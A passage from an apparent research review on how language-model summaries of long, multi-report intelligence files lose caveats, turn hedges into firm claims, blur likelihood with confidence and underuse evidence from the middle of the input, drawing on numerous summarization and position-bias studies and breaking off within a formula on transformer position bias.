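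An early test of this, *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023), used 245 news stories with ten articles each. The researchers wrote questions that different articles answered differently and checked how many of the answers reached the summary. About 96% of the sentences in GPT-4's summaries were faithful to the articles, but the summaries covered only 37% of the answers. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 98% and 36%. Coverage was this low even though the researchers had tuned the instructions to bring out the differences. Some of the missing answers, however, only added another point of view and did not contradict the rest.

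Stronger models have since improved on this, though not uniformly. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries of film reviews, where critics directly contradicted each other on at least one aspect of about 40% of the films. GPT-5 and one mid-sized model, Qwen-14B, represented the disagreement reasonably well. The same methods did much worse with smaller or differently trained models, which matters to any service that has to run a small model on a closed network.

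*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) used an event closer to the brigade file, Vlad the Impaler's night attack on an Ottoman army in 1462. The Romanian and Turkish editions of Wikipedia disagree about whether the attack succeeded. A model told only to summarize the sources scored 0.60 out of 1 for preserving the conflict, often because it adopted one side's version. It scored 1.00 when told to preserve the dispute, and also when told only to write as a peer-reviewed historian. The test covered a single event and used another model as the judge, so the exact scores mean little, but the model evidently could report the disagreement and often didn't by default.

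*ConflictScore* (2026) is less encouraging, reporting only limited gains from instructing models to balance conflicting evidence. The results probably differ partly because Creanga and colleagues extracted the conflicting claims and gave them to the model. A model summarizing forty whole reports has to find the conflicts first, and *ConflictScore* describes models merging or overlooking contradictory details when they receive all the documents at once.

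Dissent in intelligence is also scarcer than in these tests. *MODS* (2025), which concerns summaries of debatable questions, uses two collections in which the minority position has a share of 35 to 38%. In the brigade file, the agency that suspects routine maintenance might get one paragraph in forty reports. However, that paragraph would probably be labeled "dissent", a label that film critics and Wikipedia editors don't give to minority views.

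### Why caveats drop out

Lack of space may explain why some caveats are dropped, but it doesn't seem to be the only cause. A writer with 200 words will put the main claim first and may never reach the caveat. Under the plain request, however, GPT-4 Turbo made tense changes such as "did" to "does", which save no space, in about a fifth of its summaries. The human summaries in Liu and colleagues' test were shorter than the models' and still more informative. Within each system that Singha Roy and colleagues tested, longer reports had slightly more smoothing. None of these studies varied the length limit while keeping the text and model the same, so the effect of length alone is unknown.

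How often a point is repeated may matter more. A dozen reports might mention that the brigade left, while only one mentions that the clerk only heard about it from a driver. Huang and colleagues found that summaries covered an answer more often when more articles contained it. This is a correlation, and the repeated answers may also have been more important. A causal test would repeat a caveat in some copies of a file and not in others, then compare the summaries.

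The models that could not fit all ten articles in their context windows were better at covering rare answers. The researchers had first selected a few sentences from every article for these models, which may have ensured that each article was represented.

A third explanation is that models learn from text that itself has too few caveats. Scientists often generalize beyond their evidence, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models learn to do the same. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) cites a finding that 27% of biomedical papers do not discuss their limitations. But the other 73% do, and the figure covers papers, not the summaries from which a model might learn to summarize. Claude's better results also show that a model can train on huge amounts of human writing without overgeneralizing as much as LLaMA 3.3. Settling the matter would require training the same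 model twice, once on summaries with caveats and once on summaries without them, which Peters and Chin-Yee did not attempt.

Peters and Chin-Yee put more weight on preference training, in which people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred. If raters mark down answers that hedge or go into fine detail, the model will learn to make sweeping claims. Peters and Chin-Yee cite studies in which such training made models overconfident, which also affected their hedging. Their own evidence is thin. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, overgeneralized less than most of the other new models, but being a preview doesn't mean it had no preference training. Raters also do not always reward polish over content, since Liu and colleagues' annotators ranked the human summaries first overall despite finding some of the models'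 summaries more coherent. Peters and Chin-Yee did not compare one model before and after preference training, which would be a proper test.

The only cause in this group with an experiment behind it is that the model may not have read the caveat. GPT-5.6 Luna opened just 19% of the documents that it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on what the search tool returned. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave each model the full text of the documents that it had cited:

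| Condition | Luna, score of 3 or more | Sonnet 5, score of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions to match claims to evidence | 12% | 25% |

Giving the models the documents reduced the smoothing, but most of it remained until they also received the instructions. Unread text therefore explains only part of the smoothing. It would matter for an agent that searches an archive and cites what it finds, but not when an analyst pastes all forty reports into the context window.

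### From scientific caveats to intelligence caveats

None of these experiments used intelligence reports, so applying their results to the brigade file is an inference. The table pairs each of five common caveats with the nearest error that researchers have measured. The possible fabrication and the doubtful translation are invented additions to the example.

| Caveat | In the file | In a summary | Nearest measured error |
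|---|---|---|---|
| Single source | Only the clerk reports the departure | "Reporting indicates that the brigade left" | Generic claim |
| Indirect access | The clerk heard it from a driver | "A source in the supply unit reported" | Generic claim, loosely |
| Translation doubt | A verb in an intercept could mean "left" or "is leaving" | "Left" | Adopting one of two conflicting versions |
| Agency dissent | One agency suspects routine maintenance | No mention | Missing minority answers |
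| Possible fabrication | The clerk may have invented the story for money | No mention | None |

The inference is strongest for the single source and the dissent. Dropping "one source" removes a number from a claim, much as making the claim generic does, and a dissenting agency resembles the one news article with a different answer. The inference is weaker for indirect access because that caveat describes how the source learned something, while the medical coders looked at how widely a result applied.

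The standard wording of intelligence caveats could raise or lower the rates at which models omit them. A model might keep "low confidence" because it is a fixed phrase in a predictable place, or it might equally cut it as boilerplate.

Scientific abstracts offer no basis for estimating how often summaries drop a warning of possible fabrication, because abstracts do not contain warnings that the data may be made up. This is probably the most dangerous of the five caveats to lose, as human writers showed before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The other four weaken the report that the brigade left, but if the clerk invented the story, the report is no evidence at all. To measure this loss, researchers would have to plant such warnings in test files and count how many reach the summary.

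## Hedges that become firmer in summaries

Report 40 in the brigade file contains the sentence "The brigade may be moving to its wartime firing positions." Suppose a summary turns this into "The brigade is moving to its wartime firing positions." A checker with a list of key facts will look for the move, find it and tick it off, even though the hedge is gone. A faithfulness check is more likely to catch the change, but the checker has to notice the missing "may", because the rest of the sentence matches the file.

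Automatic similarity scores can stay about the same even when a summary loses hedges. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models summarize and rewrite hospital records, with and without an instruction to preserve uncertainty. The instruction made a large difference to how many hedges survived, but the outputs scored about 82% either way on BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning.

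### Measuring a change in certainty

The most thorough study of such changes is Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They asked models to reword texts, then compared the certainty of each text before and after. If *c* is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the certainty difference is:

> δ = c(model's version) − c(original)

A positive δ means that the model's version is firmer. The distortion rate is the share of texts whose certainty changed in either direction:

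> Certainty distortion = pairs with δ ≠ 0 ÷ all pairs

Nobody can measure *c* directly from a sentence. Older classifiers that score one sentence at a time were poor at detecting when a sentence became firmer. One gave 0.997 to findings that "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version that "strongly" supported it. Belem and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts without telling it which was the original. It chose from five answers, ranging from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B" with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. The model saw each pair twice, once in each order. If its two answers favoured different texts, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

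To validate the judge, 129 people rated a sample of 240 pairs. They agreed only weakly (about 0.25 out of 1). The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's. The judge is therefore at least as reliable as a single human rater, though individual raters are not very reliable at this task.

An earlier version of the judge also detected 91 of 100 sentences that the researchers had made firmer and 99 of 100 that they had made weaker. It reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs meant to be equally certain. Errors at that rate could account for the lowest distortion rates in the study, but not the highest.

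### Results for five models

The texts were 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge or similar marker. Models paraphrased the scientific findings or rewrote them for *The New York Times*, and paraphrased the X-ray sentences or simplified them for a patient. The table gives the percentage of outputs whose certainty changed.

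| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

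News rewriting had the highest rates, partly because several models adopted the style of science journalism and wrote "Scientists have discovered" where the original had "These studies provide evidence". Journalists' versions of the same findings had a rate of 23.9%, although the journalists were not given the same instructions.

Many of these changes are small. If only "Clearly" verdicts count, the rates for news rewriting fall to between 4% and 16%. Small changes can still matter in intelligence, where published standards define "likely" and "very likely" separately.

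Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On the scientific findings, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama mostly lowered it. Hedged sentences were the most likely to become firmer. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano made at least half of the least certain scientific findings firmer.

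Shortening explains some of this, since removing hedges saves words. However, when Belem and colleagues looked only at news rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models had still raised certainty in about half of them.

The X-ray rates may be the better guide to the brigade file. Belem and colleagues suggest that models were trained on many general scientific claims and may reuse familiar, firmer phrasing for them, which they cannot do for an individual patient. A report on one brigade's movements resembles the patient's X-ray in this respect. But the explanation is unproven. The researchers tested whether models were more likely to firm up scientific claims that the models already treated as true, and found no meaningful correlation.

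### Larger models and longer texts

Larger models distorted certainty less in some families but not in others. In news rewriting, distortion fell from 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, but it was 46% for the full GPT-5.4 and 44% for the nano version. The full GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 15% of its news rewrites and lowered it in 31%, whereas on X-ray paraphrases it raised certainty in 16% and lowered it in only 3%. A service therefore cannot assume that a model that mostly lowers certainty on one kind of text will do the same on another.

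Belem and colleagues also tested models on whole documents, with tasks such as summarizing an academic abstract in one sentence. Models changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims in the abstracts, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. For X-ray reports, the rate was only 2 to 5%. These figures are more tentative because nobody has compared the judge's verdicts on whole documents with human judgments. The abstracts averaged about 250 words, so summarizing them was much easier than summarizing a 60,000-word file.

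### Repeated paraphrasing, prompts and decoding

When a model paraphrased its own output five times, the scientific findings changed mostly in the first round, but the X-ray sentences kept getting firmer. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present".

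The X-ray texts had three times as many hedging words as the scientific ones, so the models had more hedges to weaken or drop, although Belem and colleagues did not test whether this caused the X-ray pattern. Intelligence reporting is also full of hedges, so its summaries seem more likely to follow the X-ray pattern than the scientific one.

Instructions helped somewhat. On the scientific findings, Belem and colleagues first told the models to preserve the meaning, then added an instruction not to hallucinate, and finally one to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three instructions, average distortion fell from 51% to 40% in paraphrasing and from 64% to 42% in news rewriting. Only the last instruction removed the tilt towards certainty. Increases and decreases in certainty then roughly cancelled out on average, but a commander could still read an individual sentence that had become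 too firm.

Models normally choose each token with some randomness, so the same input can produce different outputs, which is one of the 55th Wing's concerns about intelligence summaries. Greedy decoding removes most of this variation by always choosing the most probable token, but it increased distortion by 9 to 20% across the models, and most of the additional changes made statements more certain.

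### Hedges in clinical summaries

Most of these tests involved rewriting, but Du and colleagues also tested summaries that one clinician might hand to another. They extracted 9,184 pairs from 1,200 hospital documents. Each pair contained a medical finding, such as "pneumonia", and the words that showed how certain it was, such as "possible". They then checked whether each finding appeared in the summary and, if so, whether it was stated with the same certainty. The "guarded" instruction told models to keep hedged statements hedged.

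| Model | Instruction | Findings kept | Of those, same certainty | Of those, made definite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Plain | 55% | 43% | 42% |
| | Guarded | 68% | 63% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Plain | 50% | 46% | 38% |
| | Guarded | 62% | 63% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Plain | 53% | 44% | 38% |
| | Guarded | 59% | 56% | 29% |

With the plain instruction, Claude kept 55% of the findings and gave 43% of those the right certainty, so about 24% of the original findings were kept with their certainty unchanged. The guarded instruction raised that share to 42%. Leaving many findings out of a summary can be reasonable, but changing the certainty of those it includes is harder to justify.

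Models usually removed hedges rather than weakening them. Under the plain instruction, they moved only 5 or 6% of the findings they kept part of the way towards certainty. A model is therefore more likely to turn "may be moving" into "is moving" than to change "may" to "likely", as happened in the brigade summary.

The figures are approximate. About a third of the pairs were plain denials such as "no pneumonia", which are not hedges. Two reviewers checked a sample of the automatically extracted pairs and judged 82% of them correct.

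When Du and colleagues showed Gemini single sentences and asked how certain each was, it chose the right level 78% of the time, so failure to recognize hedges is not the main reason they become firmer in summaries. Gemini did worst on "possible", the level next to "probable". The difference between those two levels is much the same as the difference between "may" and "likely".

Summaries may preserve some kinds of hedge better than others. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summaries of Japanese videos lost conversational hedges, while formal ones became slightly more common. By analogy, an analyst's "likely" might survive better than the "I think" in an intercepted call, even though the speaker's hesitation could be the best clue to how much they knew.

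### What models mean by "likely"

A summarizer that rewords a likelihood term needs a rough estimate of the probability the term stands for. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign each of eleven probability words a number from 0 to 100. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do, but generally gave them higher values. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People disagree about the word, and some take it to mean close to zero.

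Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, then asked separately what number the word meant. For the larger GPT and Claude models, the second number was typically 4 to 7 points away from the first. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by 15 points, and four small models were off by more than 25 points, which is the average error from always answering 50. Even a 5-point gap is wider than the "almost certain" band in ICD 203. An agency that runs a small model on a closed network should be especially wary of letting it turn percentages into words.

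The hedges that a model adds to its own statements are a separate problem. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated how confident 13 models were in their answers by sampling each answer repeatedly and checking for contradictions. They worked out the average confidence behind each hedge, which was similar within one type of task but less so across types. Models seemed to rank their hedges consistently, but for most of them this depended largely on including unhedged sentences in the ranking. Without those sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3 32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

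"Likely" in a machine summary could be the analyst's term, used as ICD 203 defines it, or a word that the model generated with no fixed meaning. The reader cannot tell which without checking the report.

### Sources that have already lost hedges

A summarizer can also start from a text that is firmer than the evidence behind it. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* found that abstracts made stronger claims than discussion sections in six of eight journals. Key judgments play a similar role in an intelligence assessment. If they are firmer than the body, a model that summarizes only the key judgments will produce a summary that is also firmer than the body, even if it preserves every hedge in them.

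Abstracts may be getting firmer as well. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Hedges fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed level. This is consistent with language models removing hedges, but hedging in the journal *Science* had already declined between 1997 and 2021, so the models may not be the main reason.

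Analysts who use a model only to polish a draft also run some risk. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. Such changes do not necessarily make a text firmer, but in the same study, people who relied heavily on a model were more likely to write essays that took no side.

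### Three "likely" judgments

Lost hedges do more damage when a conclusion depends on several judgments at once. Suppose the brigade file also contains these three:

- The brigade has likely received its new missiles.
- Engineers have likely repaired the bridge on its route.
- Cloud will likely cover the firing positions on 20 March.

The commander wants to know whether the brigade could fire the new missiles under cloud on 20 March, which requires all three to be true. Each "likely" means 55 to 80%. If the judgments are independent, so that the truth of one does not affect the chances of the others, their probabilities multiply:

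> Lowest: 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.17
>
> Highest: 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.51

The chance that all three are true is therefore between 17% and 51%, which at best is about even. A summary can give a very different impression:

| Wording in the summary | Implied chance that all three are true |
|---|---|
| Each judgment keeps its own "likely" | 17–51% |
| Each becomes "very likely" | 51–86% |
| One "likely" covers the combined claim | 55–80% |
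| All three become facts | Close to 100% |

A summary can keep the word "likely" and still make an estimate firmer. If it combines three separate judgments into "The brigade will likely have its missiles, a usable bridge and cloud cover," a reader can take "likely" to cover all three together. When the judgments are independent, they don't support a probability that high for the combination.

Real judgments are often not independent. If the same clerk is the source for both the missiles and the bridge, those two judgments may both be right or both be wrong, and the joint probability could be higher than multiplication suggests. It still cannot exceed the probability of the least likely judgment, so three "likely" judgments can never justify a joint probability above 80%.

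### Likelihood merged with confidence

A summarizer can also lose information by combining a likelihood term and a confidence level in one hedge. Consider two possible judgments about whether the brigade will fire within a week:

| Likelihood | Confidence | Basis | Merged wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Low | Two weak reports of preparations | "The brigade may fire" |
| Roughly even chance | High | Several well-placed sources report that the president is undecided | "The brigade may fire" |

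In the first case, better collection on the brigade could change the estimate sharply, so another satellite pass might be worthwhile. In the second, more pictures of the launchers would add little, because the outcome depends on a decision the president has not made. The merged sentence is the same in both cases, so the commander cannot tell from it whether more collection would help.

A summary can also make a claim firmer by merging its likelihood with its confidence level. "High confidence" means only that the estimate is well founded. If "likely" and "high confidence" become "highly likely", most readers will take this to mean "very likely", which raises the probability from 55–80% to 80–95%.

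ODNI expects analysts to explain the basis for both the likelihood and their confidence. Under ICD 203, they should also identify, where appropriate, indicators that would change the level of uncertainty. A summary that merges likelihood and confidence into a single "may" omits both the explanation and the indicators.

Human analysts have made similar mistakes. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* cites a US intelligence estimate in which analysts judged "with high confidence" that Iran "will not be technically capable" of making and reprocessing the plutonium needed for a bomb until around 2015. The sentence has no likelihood term, so "will not" makes a forecast sound certain. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes gave confidence levels without explaining them, according to the National Intelligence University paper. A model that summarizes such a text cannot recover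 what the analysts left out and should not invent it.

Current models would probably be bad at inventing it anyway. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates for an event, such as a flood, and asked for one word for its likelihood and another for how certain the prediction was. They scored how well the order of each model's words matched the order of the underlying numbers, with 1 as a perfect score. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, and no model exceeded 0.40 for certainty. Giving the models the summary statistics directly did not help.

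The certainty task was arguably harder than necessary, because even the vaguest sets of estimates were fairly tightly clustered. GPT-5.4 reached 0.57 under an alternative scoring method based on how widely the estimates were spread. Still, the models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" regardless of the numbers, much as human analysts seem to default to "moderate" confidence.

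## Neglect of evidence in the middle of long inputs

The satellite report on the six launchers is the twentieth of forty in the brigade file, and that position alone may make a model less likely to use it. Researchers call this effect position bias. Early studies of news summaries found that models favoured the opening of an article. In 2023, question-answering tests revealed that models performed worse when the information they needed was in the middle of a long input.

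### Tests with questions about long inputs

Liu, Lin and colleagues ran the best-known tests in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Only one passage contained the answer. The others were on related subjects, so a model could not find the right one by topic alone. The researchers moved the passage with the answer to different places in the list and recorded how often the model answered correctly.

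These are the percentages of correct answers with 20 passages:

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by 22 points as the passage containing the answer moved from first place to tenth, then partly recovered as it moved further back. With the answer in tenth place, the model did slightly worse than with no passages at all, when it had to rely on what it had learned in training. Accuracy varied by less than five points for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct. LongChat-13B did well only when the answer came first.

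In the second task, models received a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random codes and had to return the code paired with a given one. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect wherever the pair appeared in the list, but a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a longer context window fell to 45.6% accuracy in the worst case. Putting the request before the list as well as after it brought every model close to 100%. The same change made little difference to results on the Wikipedia questions.

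A longer context window did not help in itself. When an input fitted into both versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, their scores were nearly identical.

The pattern changes with input length. The twenty passages fitted into a window of about 4,000 tokens, a twentieth of the length of the brigade file. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for long inputs, placed facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with text near the end of the input, but in the long inputs they often found a fact more reliably in the middle than at the start.

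### From questions to summaries

A summary draws on many passages and rewrites them, so its sources are harder to trace than those of an answer about a single fact. In *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) traced them by finding where each pair of adjacent words in a summary occurred in the source, then counting the matches in each twentieth of the source text. They did this for six models, including GPT-3.5, and ten collections of documents that ranged from news articles to government reports.

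Word pairs in the models' summaries came from the first fifth of the source much more often than those in human summaries did. The researchers then matched whole sentences instead of word pairs, using only the text that fit in each model's context window. The first and last tenths of the window supplied far more than their share of the matches.

Writers often put important things at the beginning and end, so counts like these cannot show that position caused the preference. Ravaut and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled test. They mixed one relevant document with four or six unrelated ones, labelled each as relevant or irrelevant, and told the models to summarize only the relevant one. Scores dropped noticeably when that document was neither first nor last. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5's summaries were less informative but still coherent, so a reader could not have detected the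 loss from the quality of the prose.

This is the best evidence in the study that position matters. Unlike in ordinary summarizing, or in the brigade file, labels marked which document the models should use. The models still failed to make full use of that document when it was in the middle.

In another test, the researchers kept the first and last documents of a set and replaced everything in between with unrelated text. On sets of scientific abstracts, Llama-2-13B kept 98% of its average score. Ravaut and colleagues conclude that models largely ignore the middle, but the 98% figure is less striking than it looks. The average includes BERTScore, which fell only from 83.0 to 82.8 in this test and also barely changed when medical summaries lost their hedges. It also includes a score for consistency with the source, which rose.

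On news articles, the models kept between 78% and 90% of their scores. Deleting the middle articles lowered their scores by at most 9%, but this may only be because articles about the same event repeat each other. Intelligence reports on one brigade also overlap, although the report on the launchers repeats nothing else in the file.

### Separating faithfulness from coverage

A model summarizing a long input might write too little about the middle documents, which lowers coverage, or make claims about them that they do not support, which lowers faithfulness. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how position affects faithfulness, separately from coverage.

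They explain the difficulty with five documents and a summary of five sentences, each perfectly faithful to a different document. If a checker scores the whole summary against each document in turn, it appears only 20% faithful to any of them, because four of the five sentences are about something else. The researchers' solution is to score each sentence against every document and keep the highest result:

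> Faithfulness of a sentence = highest support score from any single document
>
> Faithfulness of a summary = average of its sentences' scores

The hypothetical summary now correctly scores 100%. Assigning each sentence to the document that best supports it also let the researchers compare faithfulness at different document positions. In four of six collections, sentences about the middle documents were generally less faithful than those about the first or last.

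This finding concerns distortion more than omission, because the measure does not penalise missing sentences. Wan and colleagues analysed coverage separately and found that it too was either U-shaped or highest at the start, much as Ravaut and colleagues had reported. Summaries may therefore be more likely to omit or misstate reports in the middle of the input.

The researchers then had GPT-4o summarize the same documents arranged in different orders. They ranked the documents' importance by similarity to a human summary and placed the most important ones at the start, in the middle or at the end. The table gives the resulting faithfulness scores.

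| Collection | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of scientific papers | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Sections of medical papers | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| News articles | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay (100 documents) | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Putting the important documents in the middle produced the worst scores in only two of the five collections, and the best in two others. Wan and colleagues point out that this placement changed the scores most on average, but that average counts improvements as well as losses.

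The last row probably matters most for intelligence, because SummHay is the only collection in the table with inputs longer than the brigade file. Its inputs average about 88,000 words, and moving the important documents from the start to the end raised faithfulness by 22 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that models shift their focus towards the end as inputs grow. When the researchers added documents one at a time in other collections, faithfulness often fell at first and then recovered beyond a certain length. In a file of forty reports, a summary could therefore be least faithful to those near the beginning. The position may also vary by model, since Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on SummHay's middle documents than on the others, while GPT-4o and Claude Opus did worse.

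Simple instructions helped a little. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the middle documents made its sentences about them more faithful in two collections. But in the medical papers, telling it to focus on the top documents worked better for the middle ones. The researchers also generated summaries from every possible order of the documents and combined them. This method and two others that processed the documents in pieces gave less faithful summaries than the ordinary instruction.

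Automatic checkers can have the same weakness. When GPT-4o judged whether summaries were faithful, reordering the source documents changed its accuracy by up to 7.8 points, even though the summaries and the facts stayed the same.

### Evidence against a neglected middle

In *Not Lost After All* (2025), Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues dispute much of this, arguing that matching word pairs created part of the U-shape that earlier studies found in summaries. Suppose report 20 says that six of the eighteen launchers were still in their shelters, and a summary says that "a third of its launchers had not moved". The two mean the same thing but share no word pair, so the matching method would give report 20 no credit.

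The researchers instead used a model that takes a summary sentence and a source sentence together and scores how similar they are in meaning. They compared both methods with the judgments of professional annotators, who had marked the source sentences behind 2,000 summaries. On a collection of heavily reworded news summaries, the annotators had also marked 78% of the sentences that the new method selected, against 50% for word-pair matching. On a second news collection, the figures were 78% and 59%. Word-pair matching attributed too little of the summaries' content to the beginnings of articles and too much to the ends, which would help to produce the rise at the end of a U-shaped curve.

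With the better method, the models drew on later text more than human summarizers did. The table gives the average position of the source sentences, where 0 is the start of the text and 1 is the end.

| Collection | Human summaries | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| News, CNN and *Daily Mail* | 0.32 | 0.36–0.42 |
| News, heavily reworded summaries | 0.31 | 0.35–0.40 |
| Chat conversations | 0.40 | 0.43–0.45 |

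Rahimi and colleagues also joined pairs of documents in both possible orders. The models mostly took more sentences from a document when it came second. GPT-3.5, for example, took an average of 4.03 sentences from a news article when it came first and 4.77 when it came second. The models usually selected sentences from the same places within each document, though, regardless of the order. The researchers call the effect of order modest, but an 18% increase could be enough to get a minor detail into a short brief.

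When summarizing long government reports, most models drew on the different parts of the document much as human summarizers did. With scientific papers, several models relied too much on the beginning and end. Mistral-7B took 38% of its content from the first section, compared with 27% for human summarizers. Length alone therefore does not explain which parts of a document models use. Models may have learned that scientific papers state their main findings at both ends, while government reports spread them out.

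Rahimi and colleagues' stronger evidence that models use the middle of a set of news articles is that most models spread their selections across the articles about as evenly as human summarizers did. They also cite an average position near the midpoint for the selected content, but this does not show that models use the middle, because a summary that takes half its content from the first article and half from the last also has an average position of 0.5.

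The models were also small and old, even by 2025 standards. Four had between one and about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the fifth was GPT-3.5-Turbo. This limits what the study can show about current systems, but the same limit applies to Ravaut and colleagues' study, which used models of the same generation or older.

A more basic limit is that the study traced only the content that appeared in summaries, without listing the important facts in the middle of the input and checking whether the summaries included them. If a model included the weather from report 20 but omitted the launchers, the study would still count report 20 as used. Evidence that a model draws on the middle of a file is reassuring, but researchers would have to measure coverage of the key facts there separately.

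Conversations are another apparent exception. *PoSum-Bench* (Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, 2025) scored position bias in summaries of English and French dialogues and meetings. In English, ten small models had bias scores between 1.34 and 1.62 on short conversations but only 0.03 on long ones, which averaged about 20,500 tokens. Sun and colleagues warn that the lower score may not mean less bias, because a summary that covers little of a long meeting can hide a preference for one part of it.

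Scores evidently shrink as conversations get longer, even when the bias is deliberate. A control summary that copied the first 15% of a short conversation scored 1.48, while one made the same way from a long conversation scored 0.14. The models' drop from 1.4 to 0.03 therefore greatly overstates the change in their bias. They still scored well below the control on long conversations, so they were probably not selecting from just one end.

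The controlled tests leave little doubt that moving a document within the input can change how a model uses it, but they do not support a general rule that the middle is the worst position.

### How the design of a model favours some positions

Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token. The model predicts the next token from the last token's state after the final layer, so an earlier token's influence on the prediction depends on how much of its information reaches that state.

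Under causal masking, a token can receive information only from itself and the tokens before it. If an untrained network mixes all available tokens equally, the third token in a three-token text is an equal mixture of all three after one layer. But the second token is now half made up of the first, so when the third token mixes all three again in the next layer, it receives some of the first token's content from each of them. The first token's share therefore grows, and the other two shares shrink.

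Residual connections work in the opposite direction. Each layer adds its result to what a token already contains and does not replace it, so the last token keeps some of its own content. Suppose it keeps half in each layer:

| Share of the final state | 1st token | 2nd token | 3rd token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, masking only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, masking only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
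| Two layers with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The values in the last row form a small U. The middle token already has the least influence, even though the network is untrained and its tokens have no meaning.

Some position encodings, which represent where tokens stand in relation to each other, also favour late text because they reduce the attention that a token gives to distant ones. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) proved, under certain assumptions, that masking shifts influence towards early tokens, while stronger residual connections and encodings of this kind shift it towards late ones. They compared their theory with measurements in 30 combinations of trained models and texts. The average error was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for a theory without residual connections. They do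 not claim that every transformer must have a U-shaped profile.

### An exact formula for untrained networks

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, extended this kind of calculation from a few tokens to a continuous text. Let *x* be a position in the text, from just above 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and *H* the number of layers. With masking alone, the influence of position *x* on the final state is:

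> ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) ÷ (H−1)!

With one layer, this equals 1 everywhere, as in the first row of the table. With four layers, it is about 2.0 a tenth of the way through the text, 0.06 halfway through and 0.0002 at nine tenths. Early text dominates because it has the most routes to the end.

Adding residual connections gives:

> ρ(x) = (1−α)^H δ(1−x) + Σ C(H,r) α^r (1−α)^(H−r) (ln 1/x)^(r−1) ÷ (r−1)!

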